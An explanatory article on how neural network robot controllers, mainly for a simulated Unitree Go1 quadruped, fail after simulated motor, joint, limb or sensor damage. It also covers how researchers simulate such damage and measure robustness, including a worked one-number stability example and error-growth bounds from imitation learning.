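# How neural network robot controllers fail after simulated damage, and how their robustness is measured

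## Neural network controllers and inputs outside their training

A neural network controller is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the robot does what its designers want. Controllers for walking robots are usually trained in a physics simulator, on a model of the undamaged robot. When a motor weakens, a joint seizes or a leg breaks, the controller has to drive a body different from the one it was trained on.

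Researchers study this problem by damaging the simulated robot and measuring how well the controller still performs. In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2023) use the term morphological robustness for a network's ability to keep performing its task when the robot's morphology (its physical shape and structure) varies through damage or faulty production. Without this robustness, a network may lose some performance after a leg injury or, in the worst case, fail completely.

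### The control loop

The running example here is the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, three in each leg. One swings the leg sideways at the hip, one swings it forwards and back, and one bends the knee. In *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation*, You, Shamsi and colleagues (2026) train networks to walk a simulated Go1 over flat ground at whatever velocity a user commands. The task comes from *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), an open-source collection of simulated robots.

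At each step of the loop, the controller, which most papers call a policy, receives an observation. For the Go1, this is a list of 48 numbers. Twelve of them describe the trunk's velocity, its rate of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the trunk (in effect, its tilt) and the user's command, with three numbers for each. The other 36 are the angles and speeds of the twelve joints and the network's twelve commands from the previous step. None of the numbers directly gives the condition of a motor or the presence of a leg. Zakka and colleagues provide contact forces and joint torques, which would give some indication of damage, only to a second network used during training.

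From the observation the network computes twelve numbers, one for each joint. Each number shifts the joint's target angle away from a default pose, and a simple formula turns the target into a torque, the turning force at the joint:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The constant k_p sets how hard the motor pulls the joint towards its target, much like the stiffness of a spring, and k_d sets how strongly it brakes the motion. The simulator then calculates how the trunk, legs and ground interact under those torques, and the resulting angles and speeds go into the next observation. *UniLab* (2026), a training system with its own version of the Go1 task, runs this loop every 0.02 seconds for up to 20 seconds, so a full run contains 1,000 sets of commands.

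One such run, from a starting pose to a fall or the time limit, is called an episode. At every step the simulator also computes a reward. In the version by Zakka and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum that adds points for matching the commanded velocity and deducts points for slipping feet, high torque and abrupt changes of command, among other things. The return is the total reward over the episode. It depends on both how well the robot walked and how long it kept walking, because a fall ends the episode, so no more reward is added.

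### Training in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the network learns a gait by trial and error. It starts with arbitrary weights, issues commands and receives rewards, and training adjusts the weights to make commands with better consequences more probable. The common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between gathering a batch of experience with the current network and adjusting the network several times on that batch. Its scoring formula removes the benefit of changing a command's probability by more than a set fraction, typically about 20 percent, because large updates from a single batch can ruin a working network.

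Evolution strategies train a network by making many copies of it with small random changes to the weights, running an episode with each copy, and moving the weights towards the changes that earned higher returns (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*). This requires only one return per copy, with no information about single steps. *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (Najarro and Risi, 2020) trains controllers this way for the Ant, a simpler simulated four-legged robot with 8 motors and 28 input numbers, using 500 copies per round.

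Either way, training takes a lot of practice. You and colleagues train each network for 400 million steps, which at fifty steps a second is about 93 days of walking. Simulators shorten this by running thousands of robots in parallel. *MorFiC* (2026) reports completing the same number of steps in roughly two hours on a laptop's graphics processor, with 4,096 simulated environments running at once.

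Most training setups also vary the physics, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the network does not depend on one exact simulation. *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) gives typical ranges: ground friction from 0.40 to 1.25, trunk mass from 1 kg below normal to 2 kg above, and motor strength from 90 to 110 percent of normal. *MorFiC* adds delayed commands and a shove every 15 seconds.

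Most controllers are fixed-weight networks, whose weights stop changing when training ends, so they have to respond to damage using the weights they learned in training. Plastic networks are an exception because their weights keep changing by a learned rule while the robot runs. Some robots also search for a new gait by trial and error after they are damaged.

### The training distribution

A controller's existing abilities depend on its training distribution, which is the range of bodies, situations and observations in its training and how often each occurred. Domain randomisation widens this range, but not by much for injuries. A motor at 95 percent strength is well inside the ranges above, but a dead motor or one at 10 percent strength is far outside them.

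Engineers call such conditions out-of-distribution. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no generally agreed definition, and that learned models can also do badly on inputs that were rare in training. For damage tests, it makes sense to use the term for conditions that are either outside the training distribution or very rare in it.

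An observation can fall outside a controller's training even when each value in it is normal on its own. For example, a motionless knee is normal, and so is a previous command that should have swung the knee quickly. An intact robot produces this combination only for an instant, perhaps as the leg reverses direction, but a robot with a dead knee motor can produce it for many time steps in a row.

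### Three changes that arrive together

Damage can alter the control loop in three places. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for controllers under disturbance, sets out a similar scheme that applies well to damage.

Damage may change the network's observations, as when a joint sensor breaks and the network receives a wrong angle. It may also change the response to commands, so that the network issues its usual command but the joint carries out only part of it. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) model the executed command as the issued command multiplied by a health value between 0 (dead) and 1 (intact). They consider the resulting mismatch "fundamentally different from ordinary sensing noise". Finally, damage may change the body itself, so that the same torques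 produce different motion, as in Gu and colleagues' example of the Ant with altered legs.

These categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues treat a weak motor as a changed response to commands, whereas You and colleagues lower the motor's maximum torque, which could equally count as a change to the body. The choice of how to simulate an injury also has consequences. The classification matters less for the loop as a whole, because most injuries cause all three changes at once.

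If the front left knee motor of a Go1 fails mid-stride, commands to that knee no longer have any effect. The leg goes limp and cannot carry its share of the load, so the robot is now mechanically different. The sensors still work, but the observations change within a few hundredths of a second because the trunk tips and the joints move in ways they never did on the intact robot. Given these unfamiliar observations, the network outputs commands tuned for the intact robot, and those commands affect the next observation.

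Blurring a photograph shown to an image classifier causes a much milder problem than damaging a robot. The correct label stays the same, and a wrong answer does not affect the next photograph. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, this is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. In a concept shift, the relation between input and right answer changes. Their example is a drone whose slowly degrading motors make a learned model of its flight dangerously inaccurate. The Go1 with the dead knee undergoes both shifts. It produces unfamiliar observations, and even when an observation exactly matches one from training, the command that used to be right may now tip the robot over. Each observation also depends on the one before, whereas test photographs are usually independent of one another.

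There are exceptions. A broken sensor doesn't affect the motors or limbs until its false reading leads to a bad command, and a slightly weakened motor may never reach its new limit if the robot walks gently.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that combined changes are harder for controllers than single ones. In *RobustRLlib*, they tested controllers under 273 kinds and degrees of disturbance, then tested the two strongest methods under several disturbances at once on a simulated hopping robot and a pushing arm. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed score, lower than under any single disturbance, and changes to the physics did the most harm. A method's purpose also did not reliably predict its strengths. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, the one that coped best with altered commands was designed for altered observations. These experiments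 combined separate disturbances, whereas an injury produces linked ones, so they support the general point but do not estimate the effect of any particular injury.

### Catastrophic shifts

A catastrophic shift is a change from training conditions large enough that the robot may fail its task, for example by falling, rather than just score lower. The term refers to the change, whatever the outcome, so a robot may stay upright through a catastrophic shift in some episodes and fall in others.

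*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) treats failure as a yes-or-no event. A simulated humanoid earns reward by standing, and an episode counts as a catastrophic failure if its head drops below a fixed height. Average scores are a poor way to detect such failures when they are rare. One of the trained humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes, a rate that barely changes the average and that ordinary random testing can miss entirely. Damaged robots fall far more often, but their falls can still be hard to see in an average score.

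The Go1 results of You and colleagues show that a controller can earn a lower return without the robot falling. Their standard network, trained only on the intact robot, earned an average return of 33.88 on that robot, which never fell. When they weakened or disabled two motors at a time, leaving each with between zero and half of its normal torque, the return dropped to 16.89 and the survival rate, the share of episodes without a fall, dropped from 1.00 to 0.69. The same type of network, after training that included weakened and dead motors, earned a return of only 24.85 on the intact robot. The robot walked less well under this network, but it still never fell.

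Catastrophic forgetting is a network's abrupt loss of an old task when training on a new one overwrites weights that the old task needed (*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, 2016). Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated and extended that work under the same title, and confirmed that protecting the important weights reduces forgetting. A fixed-weight controller cannot forget in this sense, so its failure after damage is a different phenomenon. The damage doesn't change its weights, and the robot would walk as it did before if someone repaired the simulated leg.

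A low score after damage can reflect a failure of the controller or the limits of the damaged body. A robot with two dead motors may be unable to reach its old speed under any controller, which would make the intact score an unfair standard. The Go1 figures allow a rough split between the two causes. On the same damaged robots, the intact-trained network scored 16.89 and the best network trained on other motor failures scored 22.40. A better controller could therefore recover at least 5.5 of the 17 points that the intact-trained network lost. The other 11.5 may be out of reach for that body, or only for the networks that You and colleagues tried.

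Training on damage improved the standard network's performance on the damaged robots by two measures and worsened it by a third. The robots fell less often, with the survival rate rising from 0.69 to 0.88, and the return rose from 16.89 to 19.98. But they also followed their commands less closely, as the error between commanded and actual velocity rose from 0.205 to 0.324.

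## How damage is simulated

A damage condition specifies which parts of the robot are damaged, in what way and how severely. Researchers usually create one by changing a few parameters in the simulator. The choice of parameters matters because a motor "at half strength" can mean different things in different tests, and the leg it drives behaves differently in each.

### Weak and limp motors

You and colleagues weaken a Go1 motor by lowering the most torque it can produce:

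damaged maximum torque = ρ × normal maximum torque

The factor ρ ranges from 0 (no torque) to 1 (intact). At ρ = 0.5, the motor works normally until the controller commands more than half of the usual maximum torque, perhaps to catch the robot after a stumble.

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, scale all of the torque and not just its maximum:

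delivered torque = k × commanded torque, with k between 0 and 1

Suppose a motor can produce at most 30 newton-metres and the controller commands 10. Halving the maximum still lets the motor deliver 10, while halving the commanded torque reduces its output to 5. Because the commanded torque comes from the spring-and-brake formula with the constants k_p and k_d, multiplying it by k is equivalent to multiplying both constants by k. The joint then acts like a softer spring with a weaker brake. At k = 0.5, it sags twice as far from its target angle under the same load. With either method, a factor of zero leaves the joint limp.

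Zhang and colleagues apply their health values to the controller's commands before these reach the motors:

executed action = h ⊙ commanded action

Here h is a list with one health value per joint, and ⊙ means that each command is multiplied by its joint's health value. With health values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the commands 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4 become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. If the commands are torques, this is the same as scaling the torque. This is the case for the Walker, one of the test robots, which is a simulated two-legged figure with six joints that moves only forwards and backwards.

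Their other walking robots are the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the two-legged Cassie. On these, as on the Go1, the commands set target angles, so the damage changes the target:

target angle = default angle + s × health × command

The constant s converts commands into angles. Under this formula, the motor keeps its full strength, but a joint with a health value of 0.5 gets a target half as far from the default angle as the controller intended. At a health value of 0, the target stays at the default angle, and the motor holds the joint there with its normal stiffness. Zhang and colleagues describe a value of 0 as a "fully disabled action channel" on every robot, but a joint with that value gives way under load on the Walker and resists the load on the Go2, so their results for the two robots concern different kinds of damage.

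### Locked and stuck joints

A joint usually locks because of a mechanical fault, such as a broken gear or a jammed transmission, and goes limp because its motor has lost power. The controller can't move either joint, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Saving the Limping* that a locked joint can still support the body, while a limp one moves under any outside force. A robot can lean on a leg with a locked knee but can't bend the knee to swing the leg forward. A limp knee folds when the robot puts weight on it.

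In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) simulated a Go2 with an arm on its back, which had to walk and then reach for targets. The survival rates below, from 1,000 randomised trials, are for a comparison controller with no special provision for faults. With this controller, the robot survived a locked joint more often than a limp one at all five joints tested both ways.

| Damaged joint | Survival, limp | Survival, locked |
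|---|---|---|
| Front left knee | Failed at once | 32.4% |
| Front right hip, forwards and back | 39.4% | 60.1% |
| Rear left hip, forwards and back | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| Front left hip, sideways | 45.3% | 73.5% |
| Rear right hip, sideways | 50.2% | 71.2% |

A locked joint is not always the milder kind of damage, though. If a knee locks fully bent, the foot may not reach the ground.

A simulated joint can be locked by restricting either its commands or its movement, and the choice affects how the joint behaves. Zhong and colleagues restrict the commands, so that whatever angle the controller outputs, the joint receives a target within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed centre. Liu and colleagues restrict the movement. When the failure begins, they replace the simulator's limits for the joint with a narrow range centred on its current angle, and the joint hits a stop at either end. Restricting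 the commands means the motor never pushes the joint beyond the range, but the robot's weight still can. The stops keep the joint within its range, but the motor pushes against them whenever the controller commands an angle outside it. Liu and colleagues saw large torques when this happened and considered them a major factor in the robot's failures.

Aircraft have a similar fault when a control surface sticks. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a small uncrewed plane whose rudder (the tail surface that turns the nose) or one of whose ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll the plane) stops responding:

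stuck deflection = λ × maximum deflection, with λ between −1 and 1

At λ = 0 the surface sticks at neutral, where it can't help steer the plane but doesn't push it off course either. Zhang and colleagues test a comparable fault in a walking robot, a dead joint on the Go2. At λ = 0.5 the stuck surface constantly pushes the plane in one direction, and the remaining surfaces must counteract it. Marquis and Farhood keep λ between −0.5 and 0.5 in training because countering a fully deflected aileron could leave the other aileron too little travel to deal with wind.

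### Missing parts and broken sensors

Researchers simulate a lost or shortened leg by editing the description of the robot's body, which removes the leg's weight and contact with the ground along with its motors. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, study robots made of self-contained modules, each with its own motor, battery and sensors. In some tests they sever modules from a five-module robot, cutting at a random point so that the length of the stump varies. In others they disable modules but leave them attached. Severing a module makes the robot lighter and shifts its balance, whereas the robot must still carry or drag a disabled one. Some simulators build soft robots from small elastic cubes called voxels, and experimenters can similarly remove material by deleting some of the cubes.

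After an amputation, the network's input still includes readings from the missing part. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the severed modules keep sending sensor data and receiving commands because each has its own battery and radio. An ordinary robot would lose the leg's sensors with the leg, so the test designer has to choose values to replace their readings. If the observation measures joint angles from the default pose, filling in zeros gives the network the same angles as a healthy leg at rest.

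Simulated damage can also affect the sensors while the body stays intact. A dead sensor returns a constant, often zero, and a frozen one repeats its last reading. In *A Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms for Robot Online Adaptation*, Pieri disables one to seven proximity sensors on a simulated wheeled robot that has to roam an arena without hitting anything. Pieri notes that mechanical breakdowns tend to cause visibly odd behaviour at once, whereas a failing sensor can mislead the controller more subtly. For example, if a reading of zero normally means that nothing is near, a sensor stuck at zero gives the same reading facing a wall as a working sensor gives facing open floor.

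Simulating a frozen joint sensor takes more care. The formula for the motor's torque uses the joint's actual angle, which a real robot usually gets from the same sensor that feeds the network. If a test freezes only the network's copy of the reading, the torque formula still uses the true angle, and the simulated damage is milder than a real sensor failure.

### When damage begins and whether it changes

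The simplest test damages the robot before the episode starts and keeps the damage unchanged. You et al. do this. Zhang et al. do the same in most of their tests, but in one demonstration they weaken five joints of a Go2 robot after 1.5 seconds. A robot that is damaged from the start begins in a standing pose. Damage in mid-stride is often harder to withstand, because the robot is already moving and the failed leg may be supporting its weight. The time of failure also determines the angle at which a joint locks. Liu et al. therefore choose both the joint and the time of failure at random.

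Random timing makes scores harder to interpret. If the failure is equally likely at any moment of a 20-second episode, the robot is damaged for only 10 seconds on average, and it can survive a very late failure with almost any controller. Gravina and colleagues use random timing in training, but in their tests each fault begins 5 seconds into a 25-second run, so every robot is damaged for the same 20 seconds.

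Real faults can also develop slowly or come and go. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes a fault-injection system that simulates gradual loss of motor control as well as sudden shutdown. Marquis and Farhood test a fluctuating fault, which they call flutter. They choose one control surface, a random starting time and a duration of 1 to 10 seconds. During that time the surface does not respond to the controller and jumps between positions within 0.2 of a central λ value, holding each for 0.2 to 1 second. Afterwards it works normally. The controllers had trained only on surfaces stuck in one position.

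A standard network stayed much closer to the planned path when the rudder was stuck in one position than when it fluttered. Its largest deviation per episode averaged 11.60 metres with the stuck rudder and 79.41 metres with flutter, and its worst deviation in any episode rose from 36.83 to 159.91 metres. Marquis and Farhood also tested two designs in which a second, small network uses a description of the fault to adjust the main network's calculations. The worst deviations for these designs rose much less, from about 21 metres to 27 metres for one and 30 metres for the other.

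All the controllers received the exact position of the failed surface at every step, so the test measured how well they used this information, not whether they could detect a fault. Training stopped at a deflection of 0.5, but flutter around a central value of 0.5 can reach 0.7, so some of the extra error may come from larger deflections rather than from the fluctuation. The adjusting network does not guarantee a good result, since one variant of intermediate size deviated by more than 150 metres under flutter.

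### How many conditions to test

The number of possible conditions grows quickly with the number of damaged parts. Zhang and colleagues give each damaged joint one of four health values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0) and damage up to three of the Walker's six joints at once. The count for each number of damaged joints is the number of ways to choose the joints multiplied by the number of ways to assign health values to them:

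| Damaged joints | Choices of joints | Health values | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 4² = 16 | 240 |
| 3 | 20 | 4³ = 64 | 1,280 |
| Total | | | 1,545 |

About 83 percent of these conditions have three damaged joints, so a plain average mostly reflects those cases. A robot that loses one motor at a time could perform quite differently.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. On a robot with twelve joints, like the Go2, there are more than 32 million ways to damage exactly eight of them at these four levels. Zhang and colleagues test all 48 single-joint conditions on the Go2, but only 256 conditions for each number of damaged joints from two to eight, for a total of 1,840. For a robot arm with seven joints, they reduce the number of conditions by giving all the damaged joints in a condition the same health value, which leaves 392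 conditions with one to four damaged joints.

Symmetry can also reduce the number of damage cases to test. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests the loss of the left front leg, the left hind leg and both hind legs, and omits the mirror images. This is reasonable for the body, but a trained network may not handle damage equally well on both sides. Marquis and Farhood found small differences between the effects of left and right aileron faults in all their controllers, probably because the simulated plane is slightly asymmetrical.

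### Held-out damage

Held-out damage is damage that researchers exclude from training and use only for testing. In a zero-shot test, the controller gets no retraining or practice after the damage. How much such a test proves depends on which damage the researchers held out.

You et al. test the network on pairs of damaged motors that were not paired in training. The Go1's twelve motors form 66 pairs, of which 44 are used for training and 22 for testing. In training, 30 percent of episodes have no damage, 50 percent leave both motors in a pair with between 5 and 20 percent of their maximum torque, and 20 percent disable both. The tests use nine strengths from 0 to 50 percent for each motor, which gives 81 combinations per pair and 1,782 conditions overall. Some of these conditions also combine strengths in ways that training did not, such as one dead motor alongside one at half strength. But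 each motor belongs to 11 of the 66 pairs, so unless the split was very uneven, training included every motor failing alongside a different partner. The test therefore mainly measures whether the network can handle new combinations of the kinds of damage it was trained on.

Zhong and colleagues hold out a whole type of fault. They train their controller on weakened and limp motors and test it on locked joints. This is a bigger change, because the network has to deal with a relation between command and movement that it hasn't met before. A weak joint moves too little in response to a command and yields under load, whereas a locked joint barely moves but still bears weight. (Their main text states that training used weakened motors "exclusively", while an appendix has "primarily". If some locked joints did get into training, the test was less strict than it appears.)

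An unfamiliar fault can be easier for a controller than a familiar one. Zhong and colleagues' controller survived 91.1 percent of simulated trials with a locked joint, which was supposed to be new to it, but 80.8 percent with a limp joint, which it had trained on. The comparison controller also did better with locked joints, so the lock was probably the easier fault. A high score on held-out damage is better evidence of generalisation if an ordinary controller does badly on the same damage.

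### Simulated damage and real failures

There is little data on how often robots suffer each kind of failure in the field. *Results of the Survey* (2017), which covers failures in robotics and intelligent systems, reports that actual failure rates are rarely available and relies on participants' estimates. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015) describes individual cases, including overheating, a wireless card that drew too much current and damaged the robot's computer, and a robot that used twice as much power going forwards as backwards. These cases don't show how often such failures happen. The designer of a damage test therefore chooses the mix of conditions, and a robot's average performance across them does not estimate how reliable it would be in use.

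Simple damage models also leave out some processes involved in real failures. *Physical AI* (2026) lists overheating, worn transmissions, lost data packets, outdated commands and low battery voltage among the failures of physical robots. A single fault can cause several problems. For example, a broken cable may cut off both a knee motor and its angle sensor, but a simulator that sets the motor's torque to zero normally still gives the network a correct angle. Low voltage can weaken all the motors at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of these gaps and leave response delays and combined sensor and motor faults to future work.

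The simple models above omit heat, which matters especially because a robot compensates for a bad leg by working the others harder. In them, a motor can run at its limit for a whole episode without warming up, but on a real robot it might overheat and fail too. Damage can also change how a leg contacts the ground. A broken leg may drag a rough stump instead of a rubber foot, but a model that only weakens the motor keeps the foot's original shape and grip.

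Simulation now predicts the real behaviour of intact robots well. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) attributes this to motor models based on measurements and to training with varied physics. For damage models, however, researchers generally choose values such as ρ and k instead of measuring them on worn or broken motors. According to *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024), early fault-tolerant controllers trained by reinforcement learning failed in real-world experiments because of differences between simulation and reality.

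More recent controllers have worked on physical robots, but the damage is often still simulated. Gravina and colleagues tested theirs on Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, which kept walking on flat ground after its rear left knee lost power. They produced the fault as they had in simulation, by scaling the torque in software. The test is good evidence that the controller can control a real robot, but it can't show whether a burnt-out motor behaves like one whose torque is scaled to zero (k = 0).

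Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct check. On a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, they locked joints either by restricting the commands in software or by fixing a 3D-printed device across the knee. Their controller trained on locked joints lasted the full 20 seconds in every test. Their ordinary controller failed early with both kinds of knee lock, but it lasted seven times as long with the printed device (about 7 seconds, or 35 percent of the full time) as with the software lock (about 1 second, or 5 percent). The type of lock may not be the only reason for the difference, because the printed device was in place from the start of a run, while the software lock could begin in mid-stride. Liu and colleagues do not give the number of runs behind these percentages.

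The simulation predicted which joints would cause trouble. The ordinary controller's worst simulated failures mostly involved the knees, and on the real robot it also did badly with a locked knee or a locked forwards-and-back hip joint, but had no difficulty with a locked sideways hip joint. The simulated scores predicted performance on the real robot less accurately. The controller trained on locked joints survived for an average of 56.5 percent of the available time in simulation, on slopes and among obstacles, but for 100 percent in the physical tests.

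In simulation, Zhong and colleagues' controller performed better with locked joints than with limp ones, but their physical trials appear to show the reverse. When the real robot had to pick up objects and place them on tables, it stayed upright in 50 of 60 trials with a locked joint and 55 of 60 with a limp one. This difference could be due to chance. The choice of joint may also have mattered, because in their demonstrations the locked joint was a knee, where locking is most difficult to handle, and the limp joint was a hip.

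Yu and colleagues removed modules from their physical robot to test three amputations that had not been part of training, including one that left only a single module. In all three cases, the controller trained on other amputations moved the robot further forward than the original controller. This supports the simulated ranking of the two controllers for lost limbs. Lost limbs are probably the easiest injury to simulate accurately, since removing a part from the model also removes its weight, motor and contact with the ground.

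## How the control loop breaks down after damage

A Go1 that loses one of its twelve motors may stay upright using the other eleven. If it falls, the fall can take many time steps to develop, and the controller's commands may help cause it.

When a knee motor fails in mid-stride, the leg gives way, the trunk tips, and the network soon receives observations that rarely or never occurred in training. Its outputs for these observations have therefore had little or no testing. They may still help, perhaps by moving another leg under the trunk as they would after a shove, but they may also tip the trunk further, making the next observation even less like those in training.

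The controller has little time to correct after a leg is damaged. An object in free fall drops 30 cm in a quarter of a second, which is about twelve steps of the Go1's control loop. The three undamaged legs slow the fall, but the controller still has to find a useful response within perhaps a few dozen commands.

A robot can also stall. Without added randomness, a fixed-weight network gives the same output for the same observation. If the robot comes to rest in a pose where the network's commands don't move it, the next observation and commands will be the same. The robot can stay like this until the time limit, and it then counts as a survivor because it never fell.

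### The states a controller visits

A state is a full description of the robot at one moment, including the position and speed of every part. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define the distribution of states that a controller π visits over a run of T steps as an average:

d(π) = (1/T) × [d₁(π) + d₂(π) + … + d_T(π)]

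Here d₁(π) is the distribution of states at step 1, d₂(π) is the distribution at step 2 if π issued the command at step 1, and so on. Their average is the frequency of each state over the whole run.

This notation includes only the controller because the body stays the same in the problems Ross and colleagues study. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) lists everything the distribution depends on: the controller, the starting states and the dynamics f, the rule that turns the current state and command into the next state.

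next state = f(current state, command)

Damage replaces f with a different rule. Even with the same network and the same starting pose, the robot then visits different states.

The only reliable way to test how a controller trained by reinforcement learning will perform after damage is to run the network on the damaged body. Its training covers the states that its own actions lead to, including stumbles after a shove, but only on the intact body, so recordings from the intact robot can't show how it will perform after damage. Recordings from a damaged robot under a different controller are little better, because they contain the states that the other controller's actions lead to.

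Even a familiar observation can mislead a controller. In *DMAP*, Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis (2022) train simulated robots whose limbs vary in length and thickness. They point out that different bodies can produce identical observations but respond differently to the same command. A network that receives only the current observation has to give all those bodies the same command.

### A robot with one number

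A robot reduced to a single number is enough to show how a weak motor can make a good controller fail. Let x be the robot's tilt, with 0 meaning upright. Without control, the tilt grows by 20 percent per step, like that of a pole starting to tip over. The controller issues a command u against the tilt, and the motor delivers a share h of it:

next x = 1.2x + h × u, with u = −0.8x

Putting the second formula into the first gives

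next x = (1.2 − 0.8h) × x

The factor in brackets determines whether the robot recovers. The last column shows the tilt after 50 steps, or one second of the Go1's control loop, from an initial tilt of 0.1.

| Motor health h | Factor per step | Tilt after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0.40 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
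| 0 (dead) | 1.20 | 910 |

Losing half the motor's strength does little harm here, because the tilt still dies out quickly. The drop from 30 to 20 percent strength is much smaller, but it turns a slow recovery into a slow fall. (At h = 0, a real robot would of course have hit the ground long before the tilt reached 910.)

At h = 0.2, the original controller fails, but the body can still balance with a different one. With u = −1.1x, the factor is 1.2 − 0.22 = 0.98, so the tilt shrinks. At h = 0, commands have no effect, so no controller can balance the robot.

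A much stronger reaction is an unsafe remedy because it can destabilize the intact robot. The rule u = −5x works very well at h = 0.2, where it gives a factor of 0.2. On the intact robot, the factor is −3.8, so the tilt would switch sides and nearly quadruple in size at every step.

Real motors also have limits. Suppose the command can't go beyond 0.8 in either direction. The strongest push then reduces the tilt by 0.8h per step, while the tilt grows by 0.2|x| on its own, where |x| is its size regardless of direction. Recovery requires the push to be larger than the growth:

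0.2|x| < 0.8h, or |x| < 4h

The intact robot can recover from any tilt below 4. At half strength it can recover only from tilts below 2, and at one-fifth strength (h = 0.2) only from tilts below 0.8. The half-strength robot therefore still corrects small tilts, but it cannot recover from a shove that tilts it to 3, as the intact robot could.

The limit distinguishes falls caused by the controller from falls caused by the body. At h = 0.2 and a tilt of 0.5, the original controller lets the tilt grow to 0.52, but a full push would have cut it to 0.44, so the controller is the cause. From a tilt of 1, even a full push leaves the robot at 1.04, so the fall is already unavoidable.

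The answer also depends on how the test simulates a weak motor. In this example, h scales every command, much as Gravina and colleagues scale the torque. If damage lowered only the motor's maximum, as in the tests by You and colleagues, the motor would still carry out small commands in full. The original controller would recover from every tilt below 4h, even at h = 0.2, and the body would be the cause of all its remaining falls.

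Researchers can estimate what a damaged walking robot can still do by training a new controller on the damaged body. When the robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds, the limits of its recovery are too complex to calculate with simple algebra.

### How errors grow over time

The best-known results on growing errors come from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's commands from recorded examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small copying errors can have an effect that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the network picks a wrong command with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps,

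network's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

One wrong command can take the robot into states that the expert never visited, where the network may keep making mistakes until the end of the run. In a run of T steps, a mistake can happen at any step and affect up to T steps, so the total error can grow in proportion to T². It does grow this fast for some tasks.

Ross and colleagues give a lower limit for tasks that allow recovery:

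network's cost ≤ expert's cost + cTε

In this formula, c is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the error probability in the states that the network itself visits. For an episode of 1,000 steps with one wrong command in 10,000, the extra cost can be as high as 100 under the quadratic limit. If c is 10, the extra cost is at most 1 under this formula.

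Neither formula predicts how a damaged robot will perform, because both assume occasional mistakes on a body that stays the same, whereas damage can change the right command at every step. A controller trained by reinforcement learning also has no expert to copy, and it has already practised on the states its own commands lead to. Ross and colleagues propose a similar remedy for imitation learning, in which the network runs, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right commands, and the network is trained again on the enlarged dataset. Damage undoes much of the benefit of this practice because it changes which states the network visits.

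Recovering from mistakes also matters for damaged robots. In the one-number example, a weaker motor shrinks the range of tilts from which any controller can recover, so a mistake that the intact robot could correct can end the episode on the damaged one.

Errors can grow even faster when commands are continuous quantities such as torques. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a network's error when it runs the system can exceed its error in the states the expert visits by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The proof applies to networks whose commands depend smoothly on the current state, and to specially constructed worst cases.

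The core of the proof uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other, like the rule u = −5x on the intact robot. The recorded examples don't show which system the network will control, so a network that copies its expert well will destabilise one of the two. Damage creates a similar problem, because a controller fitted to one set of dynamics then runs on another.

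In their simulation of such a system, zero or random commands produced larger errors at first than the learned controllers did, but these errors did not build up, and both eventually did better than every learned controller. They also proved that ordinary copying avoids the problem if the expert's examples cover a wide enough spread of states. This gives some theoretical support for varied training, though their result concerns varied states on one body, not varied bodies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains the exponential growth through stability, meaning how sensitive the motion is to small changes in state or command. In the one-number robot, the factor per step determines stability, and it depends on both the controller and the motor.

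*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) shows that a fixed network can lose control without any damage. Lippi simulated a single unstable joint, loosely modelled on a powered exoskeleton. A conventional controller keeps the joint near a moving target, and a small network adds a correction. Lippi trained the network on small swings and then required large ones, for which a force that had been negligible became important.

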